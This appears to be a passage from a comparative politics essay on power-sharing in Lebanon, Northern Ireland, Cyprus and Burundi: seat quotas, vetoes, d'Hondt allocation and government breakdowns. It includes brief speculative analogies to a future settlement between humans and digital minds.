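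If all 250,000 refugees became citizens, the Christian share of the population would fall from about 32 percent to about 30, on Statistics Lebanon's figures, and Christians would keep their 64 seats. The balance between Sunnis and Shia would change more. Shia outnumber Sunnis by only about two percentage points, and the refugees equal about five percent of the citizen population, so Sunnis would become the largest sect. Shia parties therefore have their own demographic reason to oppose naturalisation, and no large party gains much from defending people who cannot vote.

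New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, has also kept newcomers off an electoral roll to protect a political balance. Lebanon's exclusion is much broader, covering work and property as well as voting, and it has lasted more than 75 years. If humans and digital minds agreed on fixed shares, existing members of both segments could have a similar reason to refuse to recognize new kinds of minds, however strong those minds' claims were.

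## Northern Ireland: vetoes, suspensions and a slow change in group sizes

Lebanon fixes the number of seats each sect holds, whereas in Northern Ireland almost every share of office depends on the latest election. In 2024 a nationalist became First Minister for the first time, and the change required neither a war nor a new constitution. But the same rules let either of two parties bring down the government, and Northern Ireland has had no working executive for more than a third of the time since its present institutions began in December 1999.

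Unionists, most of them Protestant, want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists, most of them Catholic, want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Brian Barry thought disputes of this kind, over which country people should live in, would be the hardest for leaders to bargain over. About 3,500 people died in the conflict between the late 1960s and 1998.

### The executive of 1974

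Britain closed Northern Ireland's unionist-controlled parliament in 1972 and held elections under proportional representation the next year. Three parties then agreed to govern together: the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) under Brian Faulkner, the nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), and the small Alliance Party, which draws support from both communities. At Sunningdale in England, they also agreed to set up a Council of Ireland to link the north with the Republic.

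The executive took office on 1 January 1974 and lasted less than five months. Schneckener recounts that most of the delegates in Faulkner's party rejected the deal, so he resigned as party leader but stayed on as head of the government. In February, unionists who opposed the deal won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the British parliament. In May, Protestant workers went on strike and cut the electricity supply, and after two weeks the unionist ministers resigned.

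The strikers had no legal veto, but they controlled the power stations. Most unionists also supported them, so Faulkner could no longer persuade his own side to accept the compromise.

Seamus Mallon of the SDLP called the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 "Sunningdale for slow learners". The two settlements are similar, but the later one brought in people who could have wrecked it. The talks included Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), and small parties linked to loyalist armed groups. Voters in Northern Ireland approved the result by 71 percent to 29. The Agreement also entitled any party with enough seats to ministries, without an invitation from its rivals to join a coalition. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) took ministries under this rule after campaigning against the Agreement.

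### How a cross-community vote works

At the first meeting of a new Assembly, each member registers as unionist, nationalist or other. Most business needs only a simple majority. *Full text of the agreement (5)*, printed in The Irish Times, requires cross-community support for key decisions such as the budget, which a proposal can win in two ways. Parallel consent means a majority of everyone voting, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists. A weighted majority means 60 percent of everyone voting, including at least 40 percent of each group.

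The 2022 election returned 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. The table's figures are based on all 90 members voting, although in practice the Speaker does not.

| Yes: unionists (37) | Yes: nationalists (35) | Yes: others (18) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 9 | 46 | Passes by parallel consent |
| 15 | 35 | 4 | 54 | Passes by weighted majority |
| 14 | 35 | 18 | 67 | Fails: under 40 percent of unionists |
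| 37 | 35 | 0 | 72 | Passes with every other against |

In the third row, the proposal fails even though three quarters of the Assembly support it. The DUP could block a proposal this way on its own, because it won 25 of the 37 unionist seats and the remaining 12 are less than a third. Sinn Féin could do the same with its 27 of the 35 nationalist seats.

The label "other" mattered a great deal in November 2001, when the Assembly voted on whether to re-elect the UUP's leader, David Trimble, as First Minister, alongside Mark Durkan of the SDLP. The vote required parallel consent. More than 70 percent of those voting said yes, including every nationalist, but unionists voted 30 to 29 against. Four days later, three Alliance members changed their designation from "other" to "unionist" for a second vote, and the two men won. The parties later banned members from changing designation mid-term unless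 they also change party.

### Two first ministers, one office

The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers despite their titles. They must hold office and act jointly, as the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *D'Hondt system for allocation of parliamentary positions* (2016) notes. If one resigns, the other loses office too. This rule was meant to stop either community from governing alone, but it also lets one party's leader remove the other party's leader from office.

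At first the Assembly elected the First Minister and deputy First Minister together. That became awkward once the DUP and Sinn Féin were the largest parties, since DUP members would have had to vote for a former IRA commander. Under the St Andrews Agreement of 2006, the parties nominate them instead. Normally the largest party in the largest designation names the First Minister, and the largest party in the second-largest designation names the deputy. If another party is the largest in the Assembly, it names the First Minister.

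That exception applied after the 2022 election. Unionists were still the largest designation, by two seats, but Sinn Féin was the largest party. Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin therefore became First Minister when the executive formed in February 2024, with Emma Little-Pengelly of the DUP as deputy First Minister.

### Dividing the ministries

The parties share out most other ministries by a formula that the Belgian lawyer Victor d'Hondt devised in the 1880s. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Understanding the D'Hondt Method* gives it as S / (1 + M), where S is the number of seats a party had when the new Assembly first met and M is the number of ministries it already has, not counting the first ministers' posts. The party with the highest figure picks a ministry, which lowers its figure, and the process repeats until seven ministries have been taken.

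The Assembly fills the Justice ministry first, by a cross-community vote, because neither the DUP nor Sinn Féin trusted the other with it. The post still counts towards its holder's party's share of ministries. In 2024 it went to Naomi Long of Alliance, so the party's 17 seats were divided by two, and it began the allocation of the remaining ministries with a figure of 8.5.

| Round | Sinn Féin (27) | DUP (25) | Alliance (17) | UUP (9) | SDLP (8) | Pick goes to |
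|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 2 | 13.5 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | DUP |
| 3 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 4 | 9 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | DUP |
| 5 | 9 | 8.33 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 6 | 6.75 | 8.33 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | UUP |
| 7 | 6.75 | 8.33 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 8 | Alliance |

Sinn Féin and the UUP tied in round 5. The pick went to Sinn Féin because it had more first-preference votes, about 250,000 to the UUP's 96,000. The SDLP's eight seats were too few to win a ministry, so it went into opposition. Alliance picked last because Justice was counted as one of its ministries. With a starting figure of 17 it would have picked third, but every party would still have ended up with the same number of posts.

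The Assembly finished all this in one sitting, far faster than Belgium's parties form a government, but d'Hondt lets Northern Ireland's parties take office without the agreed programme that Belgium's parties need. The 2024 executive did not settle its programme until 2025. The formula also cannot be applied until both first ministers are in place, and a single party can prevent that.

### The petition of concern

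Thirty Assembly members can demand a cross-community vote on almost anything by signing a petition of concern. Under the Agreement, a special committee was supposed to report before the vote on whether the measure met equality and human rights standards, unless the Assembly agreed across communities to skip the review. Daniel Holder, a human rights campaigner, argued in evidence to the British parliament that the parties had dropped this objective test and kept the veto (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021).

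Members lodged 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*. (Stormont is the estate in Belfast where the Assembly meets.) With 38 of the 108 seats, the DUP was the only party that could petition alone. It did so 82 times and signed four more petitions with others. Sinn Féin and the SDLP each signed 29.

The total overstates the number of separate disputes, since 84 percent of the petitions concerned 14 bills, often blocking one amendment after another. The DUP used petitions against 47 amendments to a single welfare bill, and Sinn Féin and the SDLP then petitioned against the bill itself. The subjects of the petitions are more informative than their number. Welfare cuts affected both poor unionists and poor nationalists. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked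 it. The standards commissioner had found five members guilty of misconduct, and petitions spared three of them any punishment.

The legal scholar Alex Schwartz pointed out in 2014 that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007 despite the petition veto, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. This is good evidence that vetoes did not stop the Assembly from legislating, but it leaves out the bills that ministers never introduced because they expected a veto. Holder called the petitions that members lodged the tip of the iceberg and warned, according to Hansard, that reform could move the problem to other vetoes. Under the St Andrews rules, for instance, any three ministers can demand a cross-community vote inside the executive.

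The problem had already shrunk before the 2022 reform. From the 2017 election the Assembly had 90 seats instead of 108, but a petition still needed 30 signatures, and no party has won that many seats since. The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* (2022) then required signatures from more than one party, or from an independent, along with a 14-day wait and a second set of 30 signatures at the end of it. Members can no longer petition to stop sanctions for misconduct or to block a bill at its first debate on general principles.

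Some of the reform took much longer. In January 2026 the SDLP complained in *Petition of concern confusion exposes Stormont farce* that the Assembly still had not written all the necessary standing orders, which had let members petition against a non-binding motion on observer status in the European Union. By December that gap seems to have closed, but the provisions for committee scrutiny were still missing, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026).

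The Act requires a petition to have signatures from two parties, but both can come from the same community. On 24 November 2026, a petition started by the DUP and supported by the other unionist parties blocked a Sinn Féin bill that would have made the education department plan for staffing Irish-language schools. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that 43 of the 73 members present backed the bill. That was one vote short of the 44 needed to reach the overall threshold of 60 percent, but the bill would have failed even with that vote because it lacked unionist support.

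The veto was at least designed for subjects like language, but Schwartz doubts that the bill would have harmed unionists. He proposes that a petition be presumed legitimate when it concerns flags, language or national identity, but that a panel or court could reject it if the bill would do no appreciable harm to the other community. This is a sensible way to settle who decides whether an interest is vital, provided both communities trust the panel. A petition panel for humans and digital minds would be harder to staff, because it is hard to think of anyone who belongs to neither group.

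### Long stoppages, few killings

After a few short suspensions in 2000 and 2001, the institutions stopped three times for years.

| Period | Immediate cause | Who ran the departments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Allegations of an IRA spy ring at Stormont, and unionist threats to leave | British ministers |
| January 2017 to January 2020 | Sinn Féin's deputy First Minister resigned over a costly heating subsidy introduced under a DUP minister | Civil servants |
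| February 2022 to February 2024 | The DUP's First Minister resigned over checks on goods arriving from Britain after Brexit | Caretaker ministers, then civil servants |

The 2022 Act extended the deadline for filling the two top posts from two weeks to as many as 24 weeks after a new Assembly first meets. The parties missed that deadline in October 2022. The British government was supposed to call another election, but parliament repeatedly postponed it because few people expected an election to change the DUP's mind.

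Meanwhile, political killings almost ended. The conflict killed nearly 500 people in 1972. The yearly total fell from about a dozen in 2002 to a handful in 2006, according to police figures, while Northern Ireland had no power-sharing government. It has been below five in most years since. The IRA finished disarming in 2005, during the longest stoppage, whereas Hezbollah stayed armed while in government.

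The executive does not deserve most of the credit for the peace, which grew stronger in its absence. Killings fell sharply after the main armed groups declared ceasefires in 1994, before the executive existed. The Agreement also released prisoners, led to a new police service and gave nationalists a peaceful route to a united Ireland, and these parts of the settlement kept working when the Assembly was not functioning. Even so, each side knew during a stoppage that it could return to government only with the other, and Sinn Féin may have valued even a suspended share of power more than a return to violence.

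The stoppages did harm people in other ways. Hospital waiting lists grew, and civil servants could not lawfully take many major decisions. Some changes happened because the Assembly was not sitting. Westminster legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland during the second stoppage, when no petition of concern could block it.

### Plans to stop one party from closing the government

Relations between the parties worsened again in 2026, after an old dispute resumed over a march at Drumcree by the Orange Order, a Protestant association. In October the three main unionist parties backed a no-confidence motion in O'Neill, according to The Irish Times' *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O’Neill* (2026). Unionists cannot vote her out without nationalist support, because removing a minister takes a cross-community vote. The DUP could still force her from office by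 withdrawing its deputy First Minister, but The Irish Times' *Stormont staggers on, but this is a dangerous moment for Northern Ireland* (2026) found little desire to end power-sharing.

Sinn Féin and the SDLP both want to stop a party from closing the institutions by walking out. Under the Sinn Féin plan, smaller parties could replace larger ones that leave, which Emerson (2026) calls opt-out power-sharing in *Sinn Féin’s plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they’re being ignored*. This is quite a change for a party that used a resignation to close the institutions in 2017. The SDLP would also pass the nomination to the next eligible party, rename the two leaders Joint First Ministers and scrap the extra executive vetoes from St Andrews. Later it would consider voluntary coalitions (4ni, *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate*, 2026). It wants the most urgent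 changes made before the next Assembly election, due in May 2027.

If the DUP walked out during the present Assembly and the UUP took its place, the new deputy First Minister's party would have won nine of the 37 unionist seats. Public services would benefit from having ministers, but the executive would resemble Faulkner's, with a unionist leader whom most unionists had not chosen. The plan would work best against a party that walks out over something its voters care little about. If they cared a great deal, the plan could keep the government open but lose the support of the community it was supposed to include.

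### A slow change in the balance

Catholics made up about a third of the population in the 1920s. The census figures below count people by the religion they belong to or grew up in.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Protestant background | 53.1% | 43.5% |
| Catholic background | 43.8% | 45.7% |
| Other religions or none | 3.1% | 10.8% |

A Protestant lead of about nine points became a Catholic lead of about two. This is a historic change in a territory whose border was drawn to secure a Protestant majority, but it averaged only about half a point a year. Most of it came from a fall in the Protestant share of the population, as the Catholic share barely rose.

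The Assembly's seats changed in a similar way. In 1998, unionists won 58 of 108 seats, nationalists 42 and others 8. In 2022, nationalists won 35 of 90 seats, the same 38.9 percent share as in 1998. Over that period the unionist share fell from 54 percent to 41, and the share held by others rose from 7 percent to 20.

A nationalist became First Minister although overall support for nationalists had not grown. Sinn Féin had taken votes from the SDLP, while the unionist vote shrank and split among several parties. The rules easily accommodated this because they give the post to the largest party and don't mention Protestants or Catholics. Apart from its three designations, Northern Ireland's system is a liberal consociation. Unionists lost the senior title but kept their vetoes and equal power in the joint office. A rule reserving the First Minister's post for a unionist, as Lebanon reserves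 its presidency for a Maronite, would by now be a serious grievance.

Northern Ireland's formula for allocating ministries has been tested only by gradual changes in group size, and it is reapplied only after an election, normally every five years. A digital population that started at a tenth of the total and doubled every year would outnumber humans in a little over three years, before the first reallocation.

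### Members who are neither

In a long-running annual survey, the share of people calling themselves neither unionist nor nationalist reached half in 2018. Far fewer vote for parties outside the two blocs, but Alliance more than doubled its seats in 2022, from eight to 17. In a cross-community vote, an Alliance member's vote counts only towards the overall total, while a unionist's vote also counts towards the unionist threshold.

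Schwartz has tried to measure Alliance's disadvantage with the Penrose and Banzhaf indices, which count how often a party's vote would change the result if every combination of yes and no votes by the parties were equally likely. Alliance is often decisive under simple majority voting, because neither bloc has a majority without help. Slugger O'Toole reports that Alliance loses about 41 percentage points of this power under cross-community rules. Only the DUP gains. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the indices' assumption is unrealistic: Sinn Féin and the DUP do not vote at random. But Alliance is plainly worse off, and its disadvantage has grown with its vote.

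The rules make a vote for Alliance less useful on the most important questions. They also let Alliance name one of the first ministers only if it becomes the largest party, or if members designated "other" outnumber the unionist or nationalist members. Uploaded humans might face the same problem in a human-digital settlement, and so might people who did not want their species or substrate to decide how their vote counted.

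The Detail reports that an Assembly committee once considered replacing the petition with a weighted majority of 65 percent and no designations. Without designations, an Alliance vote would count the same as any other. In the 2022 Assembly, 65 percent was 59 votes, so 32 members could have blocked a bill, and unionists and nationalists each had more than that. At 60 percent, blocking a bill would have taken 37 members, which was exactly the number of unionists and more than the number of nationalists. A bloc that fell below a third of the seats would lose its veto at either threshold, so this reform suits groups of roughly equal size far better than a shrinking one.

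### Horowitz against McGarry and O'Leary

Donald Horowitz would reform elections first, because he thinks consociational rules rely on leaders to compromise in office after they have won votes by promising not to. He favours a system in which politicians need votes from the other community, so that moderation helps them get elected. He calls this vote-pooling, and the usual method is the alternative vote, in which voters rank candidates for a single seat.

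Suppose that in a district of 100 voters, a hardline unionist has 42 first preferences, a moderate unionist 38 and a nationalist 20. Under simple plurality, the hardliner wins. Under the alternative vote, nobody has a majority, so the nationalist is eliminated and those 20 votes transfer to the voters' second choices. If 13 of them go to the moderate, the moderate wins with 51. The moderate therefore has a reason to offer nationalists something during the campaign.

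Horowitz also expects guaranteed shares and vetoes to cause deadlock. Leaders who hold a veto will not give it up, so a bad arrangement is very hard to reform. If the rules reward politicians for belonging to a group, they will keep reminding voters which group they belong to. In a 2002 article on the Agreement, Horowitz argued that unusual circumstances had produced an unusually complete set of consociational guarantees, which would be difficult to operate.

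John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, the political scientists who have defended the Agreement at greatest length, reply that vote-pooling would have favoured moderates, when making peace required including hardliners. A government of moderates that left the hardliners out had already failed in 1974. Parties linked to armed groups needed a share of power that did not depend on second preferences from their opponents' voters. Nationalists would also have had little reason to accept a system that, in much of Northern Ireland, let them choose between unionists but rarely elect a nationalist.

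The effect of vote-pooling also depends on the size of each group of voters. If the district has 45 nationalists, 30 supporters of the hardline unionist and 25 of the moderate, the moderate is eliminated first. Most of the moderate's votes then go to the hardliner, who wins. In a district where humans were one voter in a hundred, a digital candidate would need their support only when the contest among digital voters was very close.

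McGarry and O'Leary do not think that institutions created the two identities or could easily dissolve them. But they share some of Horowitz's unease about fixing groups in law, so they prefer liberal rules such as d'Hondt to designations. They point out that the Assembly's electoral system, which lets voters rank candidates for several seats in each district, already allows people to support moderates across the divide without making anyone's seat depend on such support.

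Events have supported each side on different points. In 2003 the DUP and Sinn Féin overtook the more moderate UUP and SDLP, much as Horowitz would expect. But both parties then moved towards the centre. Ian Paisley, who had opposed power-sharing for decades, became First Minister in 2007 alongside the former IRA commander Martin McGuinness. Including the hardliners probably changed them more than excluding them would have.

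Horowitz's argument about deadlock is the stronger one. Sinn Féin's share of the vote rose by about four points at the election after its 2017 walkout, and the Institute for Government observes in *Northern Ireland’s “government in name only” is failing to deliver* that the dominant parties do not seem to suffer for poor results. Identities have proved less fixed than Horowitz feared, since a fifth of Assembly members now refuse both labels despite the penalty. But this change took more than twenty years, and the parties that benefit from the designations can still block their removal.

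### Two governments and a border poll

Northern Ireland's politicians can leave power-sharing partly because Britain will keep the territory running. Britain remains sovereign and can legislate for Northern Ireland without the Assembly's consent. During stoppages it passed budgets and set deadlines, and it paid for some of the deals that restored government, including a package worth £3.3 billion in 2024.

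The Irish government cannot legislate for Northern Ireland, but nationalists see it as a protector, and it helped negotiate most of the settlements. It meets the British government in a standing conference, where both must agree to every decision and neither gives up any sovereignty. The Irish Times' *Full Text Of The Agreement (8)* recognises Ireland's "special interest" in Northern Ireland. Hardly any other divided society has had two outside governments that were both rich, democratic and mostly on good terms. But they have not always been neutral arbiters, and the last stoppage of power-sharing was a protest against a trade agreement that Britain had signed.

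The two governments must also carry out the result if Northern Ireland votes to leave the United Kingdom. Under the terms reproduced in British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its voters choose a united Ireland, and the Republic must also consent to unity. The British minister responsible for Northern Ireland may call a border poll at any time, and must call one if a majority of those voting appears likely to choose unity. Polls must be at least seven years apart.

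The Agreement gives no test for "likely". The minister could look at opinion polls, election results or the census. A Belfast court ruled in 2020 that the government did not have to publish its criteria. Opinion polls have generally shown more support for the Union than for unity. The last border poll in Northern Ireland was in 1973, and most nationalists boycotted it.

This clause is far more majoritarian than the rest of the settlement. A vote to leave the United Kingdom and join Ireland needs only a simple majority, even though a bill on Irish-language teachers needs support from both communities. Nationalists could hardly have accepted a unionist veto on unity, since it would have made their central aim unattainable however many people came to share it. Majority rule let them pursue unity by persuasion. Unionists gained a promise, which Ireland wrote into its constitution, that unity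 would not happen without majority consent in Northern Ireland.

Both sides also got some protection in case they lost. Whichever country governs Northern Ireland must do so with "rigorous impartiality", and people there keep the right to British citizenship, Irish citizenship or both. Unionists who expect to become a minority one day therefore have a reason to uphold these protections for nationalists now.

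The seven-year gap between polls works because the electorate barely changes in that time. At the pace of the past two decades, the balance between the two religious communities would shift by about four points over seven years. If the other voters copied themselves between polls, a human minority that won a vote on its own future by ten points could not count on the same result seven years later.

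## Cyprus and Burundi: small minorities with large guaranteed shares

Each of Northern Ireland's two main communities makes up more than two fifths of the population, so neither gives up much when they are treated as equals. Cyprus in 1960 and Burundi in 2005 each gave a group with less than a fifth of the population between 30 and 50 percent of the ministers, members of parliament and soldiers. Cyprus's arrangement broke down after a little over three years. Burundi's quotas are still in force after more than twenty years, although one party now holds every elected seat in parliament.

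### Independence as a second choice

Galo Plaza, a former president of Ecuador, mediated in Cyprus for the United Nations after power-sharing had failed. According to his *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* (1965), the 1960 census counted 442,521 Greek Cypriots and 104,350 Turkish Cypriots, who made up about 18 percent of the island's population. The two communities had different languages, religions and schools, but they lived side by side. Of 619 villages, 393 were wholly or mostly Greek Cypriot, 120 were Turkish Cypriot and 106 were mixed. The villages were not clustered by community, so creating a Turkish Cypriot region would have required moving many people.

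Neither community had asked for an independent republic. Greek Cypriots had begun an armed revolt against British rule in 1955 to achieve *enosis* (union with Greece). Turkish Cypriot leaders feared Greek domination and came to demand *taksim* (partition of the island). In February 1959 the Greek and Turkish governments agreed in Zurich to create an independent state in which both union and partition were ruled out. Britain accepted the plan in London eight days later and kept two military bases. The leaders of both communities also accepted it there, but Schneckener notes that they had taken only a partial and indirect part in the negotiations.

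### The constitution of 1960

Greek Cypriots elected a Greek president and Turkish Cypriots elected a Turkish vice-president. The president chose seven ministers and the vice-president three. The civil service was also split 70:30, and the planned army of 2,000 was split 60:40. The 50-seat House of Representatives was split 70:30, and each community elected its own members. A Turkish Cypriot's vote for the House therefore weighed about 1.8 times as much as a Greek Cypriot's. Article 62 of Legislationline's *Constitution of the Republic of Cyprus* (1960) required the votes of two thirds of each community's members to change the number of seats.

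Because the communities were so mixed, most autonomy was personal rather than territorial. Each community had an elected Communal Chamber that ran its religious affairs, schools and family law and could tax its own members. The exception was local government in the five main towns, where the constitution required separate Greek and Turkish councils.

The president and the vice-president each had a final veto over laws and decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security, with some exceptions. On most other matters they could only send a decision back once for reconsideration, although Schneckener writes that they could block any decision. In the House, laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed a majority of each community's voting members, so either community could block them. If all 50 members voted, eight of the 15 Turkish Cypriot members could defeat an income tax bill that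 the other 42 members supported.

Nobody could lawfully amend the "Basic Articles" that contained the Zurich and London terms. If the majority came to think the shares were unfair, it had no legal way to change them, even with the minority's consent.

### Taxes, town councils and the army

Turkish Cypriot members of the House wanted the government to carry out the 70:30 rule in the civil service and set up the separate town councils. They could veto tax bills and withheld their votes partly to press these demands, and the House failed to pass an income tax law. Lijphart had expected the fear of retaliation to make leaders use their vetoes sparingly. In Cyprus, each side thought the other had broken the bargain first and saw its own actions as retaliation.

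The president and vice-president could not agree on boundaries for the town councils. Many Greek Cypriots saw divided towns as a step towards partition, while Turkish Cypriots saw their own councils as a right they had already won. In 1963 the government tried to replace the councils with appointed boards, and the Turkish Communal Chamber passed a law to keep them. The Supreme Constitutional Court, which had one judge from each community and a neutral German president, struck down both measures. Its president resigned soon afterwards. Plaza observed that such a court could interpret the constitution but could not resolve a political difference.

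Both sides accepted the army's 60:40 ratio on paper but disagreed about whether to apply it within each unit or only across the army as a whole. A majority of the ministers decided that every unit should contain both communities. The vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, wanted separate units and vetoed the decision. Mixed units would be hard to turn against either community, but Greek Cypriots would outnumber Turkish Cypriots in each of them. Separate units could protect Turkish Cypriot villages but could also become the core of a rival army. The planned army never took shape, and both communities built up irregular forces that were not subject to any ratio.

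### Makarios's thirteen points

On 30 November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen constitutional amendments. They would have abolished both leaders' vetoes and the requirement for separate majorities in the House, and unified the town councils, the courts and the police. The shares of public posts would eventually have matched the population, which Makarios put at 81.14% Greek and 18.86% Turkish. Those figures leave out British residents and count the small Armenian and Maronite communities as Greek.

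Turkish Cypriot leaders refused to discuss any of the proposals. They held that the republic rested on two communities, and that calling one a majority and the other a minority denied this. They also thought the constitution had never had a fair trial, because Greek Cypriots had not tried to carry it out in good faith. *Revisiting Cyprus 1963-4* (Mallinson, 2024) argues that the British Foreign Office promoted and worked on the proposals while denying any involvement. Britain was one of the three guarantors of the constitution, which the proposals would have dismantled.

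Fighting broke out on 21 December 1963. Greek and Turkish Cypriots still dispute whether the Turkish Cypriot ministers and members of parliament walked out or were driven out. Plaza notes that the barricades in Nicosia would have kept them from their offices whatever their motives. The remaining members then passed laws on taxes, unified town councils and conscription, which settled the old disputes in the majority's favour. The 1960 constitution is still formally in force in the south of the island, where parliament still reserves seats for Turkish Cypriots. Those seats have been empty since the Turkish Cypriot members left.

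### An unfair share and a reasonable fear

The Greek Cypriots' complaint was strongest on jobs. The constitution reserved 30% of civil service posts for Turkish Cypriots, whose share based on population would have been about 19%. Schneckener thinks the mistake was to apply over-representation so strictly and so widely, without a long transition. In South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province of Italy, a 1976 law raised German-speakers' share of public jobs gradually over about 25 years, so civil servants could usually keep their posts. Belgium sets an overall balance between its language groups but lets it vary between offices.

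The Turkish Cypriots most feared losing their vetoes. Without them, their 15 members out of 50 could lose every vote, and many of the other 35 wanted to merge the country with Greece. The Akritas plan, a secret Greek Cypriot document that a newspaper published in 1966, treated amending the constitution as a step towards union. Historians disagree about how far Makarios endorsed it, but it shows that the fear had some basis. Makarios could have proposed fairer job ratios while keeping a Turkish Cypriot veto over union and defence. Instead, his thirteen points sought to change the ratios and remove the vetoes together, which made a reasonable complaint about jobs look like part of a plan for domination.

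Schneckener lists eleven conditions that favour power-sharing and finds that Cyprus met none of them, whereas Belgium met all eleven. Turkish Cypriots, for instance, were poorer than Greek Cypriots, and the gap widened after independence. The comparison is limited as evidence because some of the conditions, such as leaders who respect the settlement, come close to describing success. Schneckener also argues persuasively that compromise brought no electoral reward, because each leader needed votes only from one community and did not need the other side to form a government.

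In a 1960 treaty, Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the constitution, and each reserved the right to act alone to restore it if they could not act together. Greece also stationed 950 soldiers on the island and Turkey 650. The treaty was meant to reassure both communities, but it gave each of them a patron, which probably made refusing to compromise seem safer. In 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup by supporters of *enosis*. Turkey invoked its right under the treaty and invaded. The invasion did not restore the constitution, and the island has been divided since.

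### Burundi before the quotas

The usual estimate for Burundi is 85 percent Hutu, 14 percent Tutsi and one percent Twa. The census does not record ethnicity, according to Burundi Times' *UN reviews Burundi's Ethnic Quota System amid progress reports*, so, as in Lebanon, there is no recent count to check the estimate against. Hutu and Tutsi speak the same language and live in the same places, and neither group campaigns for union with another state.

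Belgian colonial rulers favoured the Tutsi, and after independence in 1962 a mostly Tutsi party, UPRONA, gradually monopolised power. Iwacu's *Région Centre/Gitega : Des décennies de discrimination systémique* (2026) cites a member of Burundi's truth commission, who said that officials in some primary schools secretly marked pupils' exam papers with the letters *i* and *u* to keep Hutu children out of secondary school. In 1972, after a Hutu uprising that killed many Tutsi, the Tutsi-led army killed an estimated 100,000 to 300,000 Hutu, starting with the educated.

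Melchior Ndadaye, the first Hutu president, won a free election in June 1993. Tutsi officers assassinated him in a coup that October. *Mission Accomplished?* (Vandeginste and Raffoul, 2023) describes the coup as the use of a "non-institutional veto", a phrase borrowed from another scholar. The civil war that followed killed about 300,000 people. Hutu politicians had learned that winning an election gave them little power while Tutsi officers commanded the army. Tutsi politicians, who had watched the 1994 genocide of Tutsi in neighbouring Rwanda, feared what a Hutu majority would do if it controlled both the government and the army.

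### The Arusha Agreement and the constitution of 2005

Seven mostly Hutu parties and ten mostly Tutsi ones negotiated in Arusha, Tanzania, with the country's former president Julius Nyerere and later Nelson Mandela as mediator. The August 2000 agreement included a draft constitution with ethnic quotas, and a revised version of that constitution took effect in 2005.

Burundi's 2005 constitution divided the ministries and the National Assembly 60:40 between Hutu and Tutsi, and the Senate equally. It added three Twa members to each house. Neither group could have more than half of the army or the police. Two vice-presidents, from different ethnic groups and different parties, assisted the president. In local government, where Tutsi had long held most of the power, no group could have more than 67 percent of the administrators.

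These rules over-represent the smaller group far more than those of Cyprus did.

| | Cyprus, 1960 | Burundi, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group's share of the population | about 19% | about 14% |
| Its share of ministers | 30% | 40% |
| Its share of the lower house | 30% | 40% |
| Its share of the army | 40% (planned) | 50% |
| Lower-house seats per person, compared with the larger group | 1.8 times | 4 times |
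| Soldiers per person, compared with the larger group | 2.9 times | 6 times |

(The Cypriot figures leave out British residents and other foreigners.)

Burundi's settlement was more unfair to the majority than Cyprus's, but the Hutu did not revolt over it. One reason is that they compared their shares with what they had before. Half of an army that had excluded and killed them was a large gain. Greek Cypriots had expected to govern the island once the British left, so 70 percent felt like a loss. A digital majority that started with no seats might likewise be content with 60 percent for a while, but its later members might instead compare their share of seats with their share of the population.

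Parity in the army protected both groups. Tutsi soldiers kept half the places, so a Hutu government could not easily turn the army against Tutsi civilians. Former Hutu rebels also joined, which made another coup like the one in 1993 harder to organise. Burundi had to merge forces that had fought each other for years, whereas the Cypriots were arguing about an army they had yet to create.

The constitution also gave Tutsi members a veto. The Assembly needed a two-thirds majority to take decisions, so Tutsi members, who held 40 percent of the seats, could block any decision if they all voted no. But Burundi's electoral system made it unlikely that they would vote together.

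### Tutsi members of a Hutu-led party

At Arusha the Tutsi parties asked for separate electorates, with Tutsi voters choosing Tutsi members and Hutu voters choosing Hutu members, much as in Cyprus. They warned that Burundi would otherwise elect "unrepresentative Tutsis". The Hutu parties refused, and so did the mediators, who thought separate electorates would deepen the division.

Burundi requires every party to put forward a mixed list, in which no more than two of any three successive candidates may belong to the same ethnic group. Voters choose a list and cannot change its order. If a Hutu-led party wins six seats in a province, its first six candidates take them, and at least two of the six must be Tutsi. If Tutsi win less than 40 percent of the seats overall, the electoral commission appoints extra members to make up the difference. An electoral college of local councillors from all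 ethnic groups chooses one Hutu and one Tutsi senator for each province.

The lists changed party politics quickly. The CNDD-FDD, a Hutu rebel movement until 2003, won the 2005 election with Tutsi candidates on its lists. Vandeginste and Raffoul report that ethnic appeals largely disappeared from campaigns, and that the main rivals became two parties that had both grown out of Hutu rebel groups. After the 2020 election, 39 of the CNDD-FDD's 86 Assembly members were Tutsi, including 14 whom the commission had appointed.

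The Tutsi parties' warning also came true. Those 39 members owe their seats to a Hutu-led party. Since a court ruling in 2008 and a new electoral code in 2009, members who disobey their party lose their seats, so a Tutsi member who used the veto against the government could soon be out of parliament.

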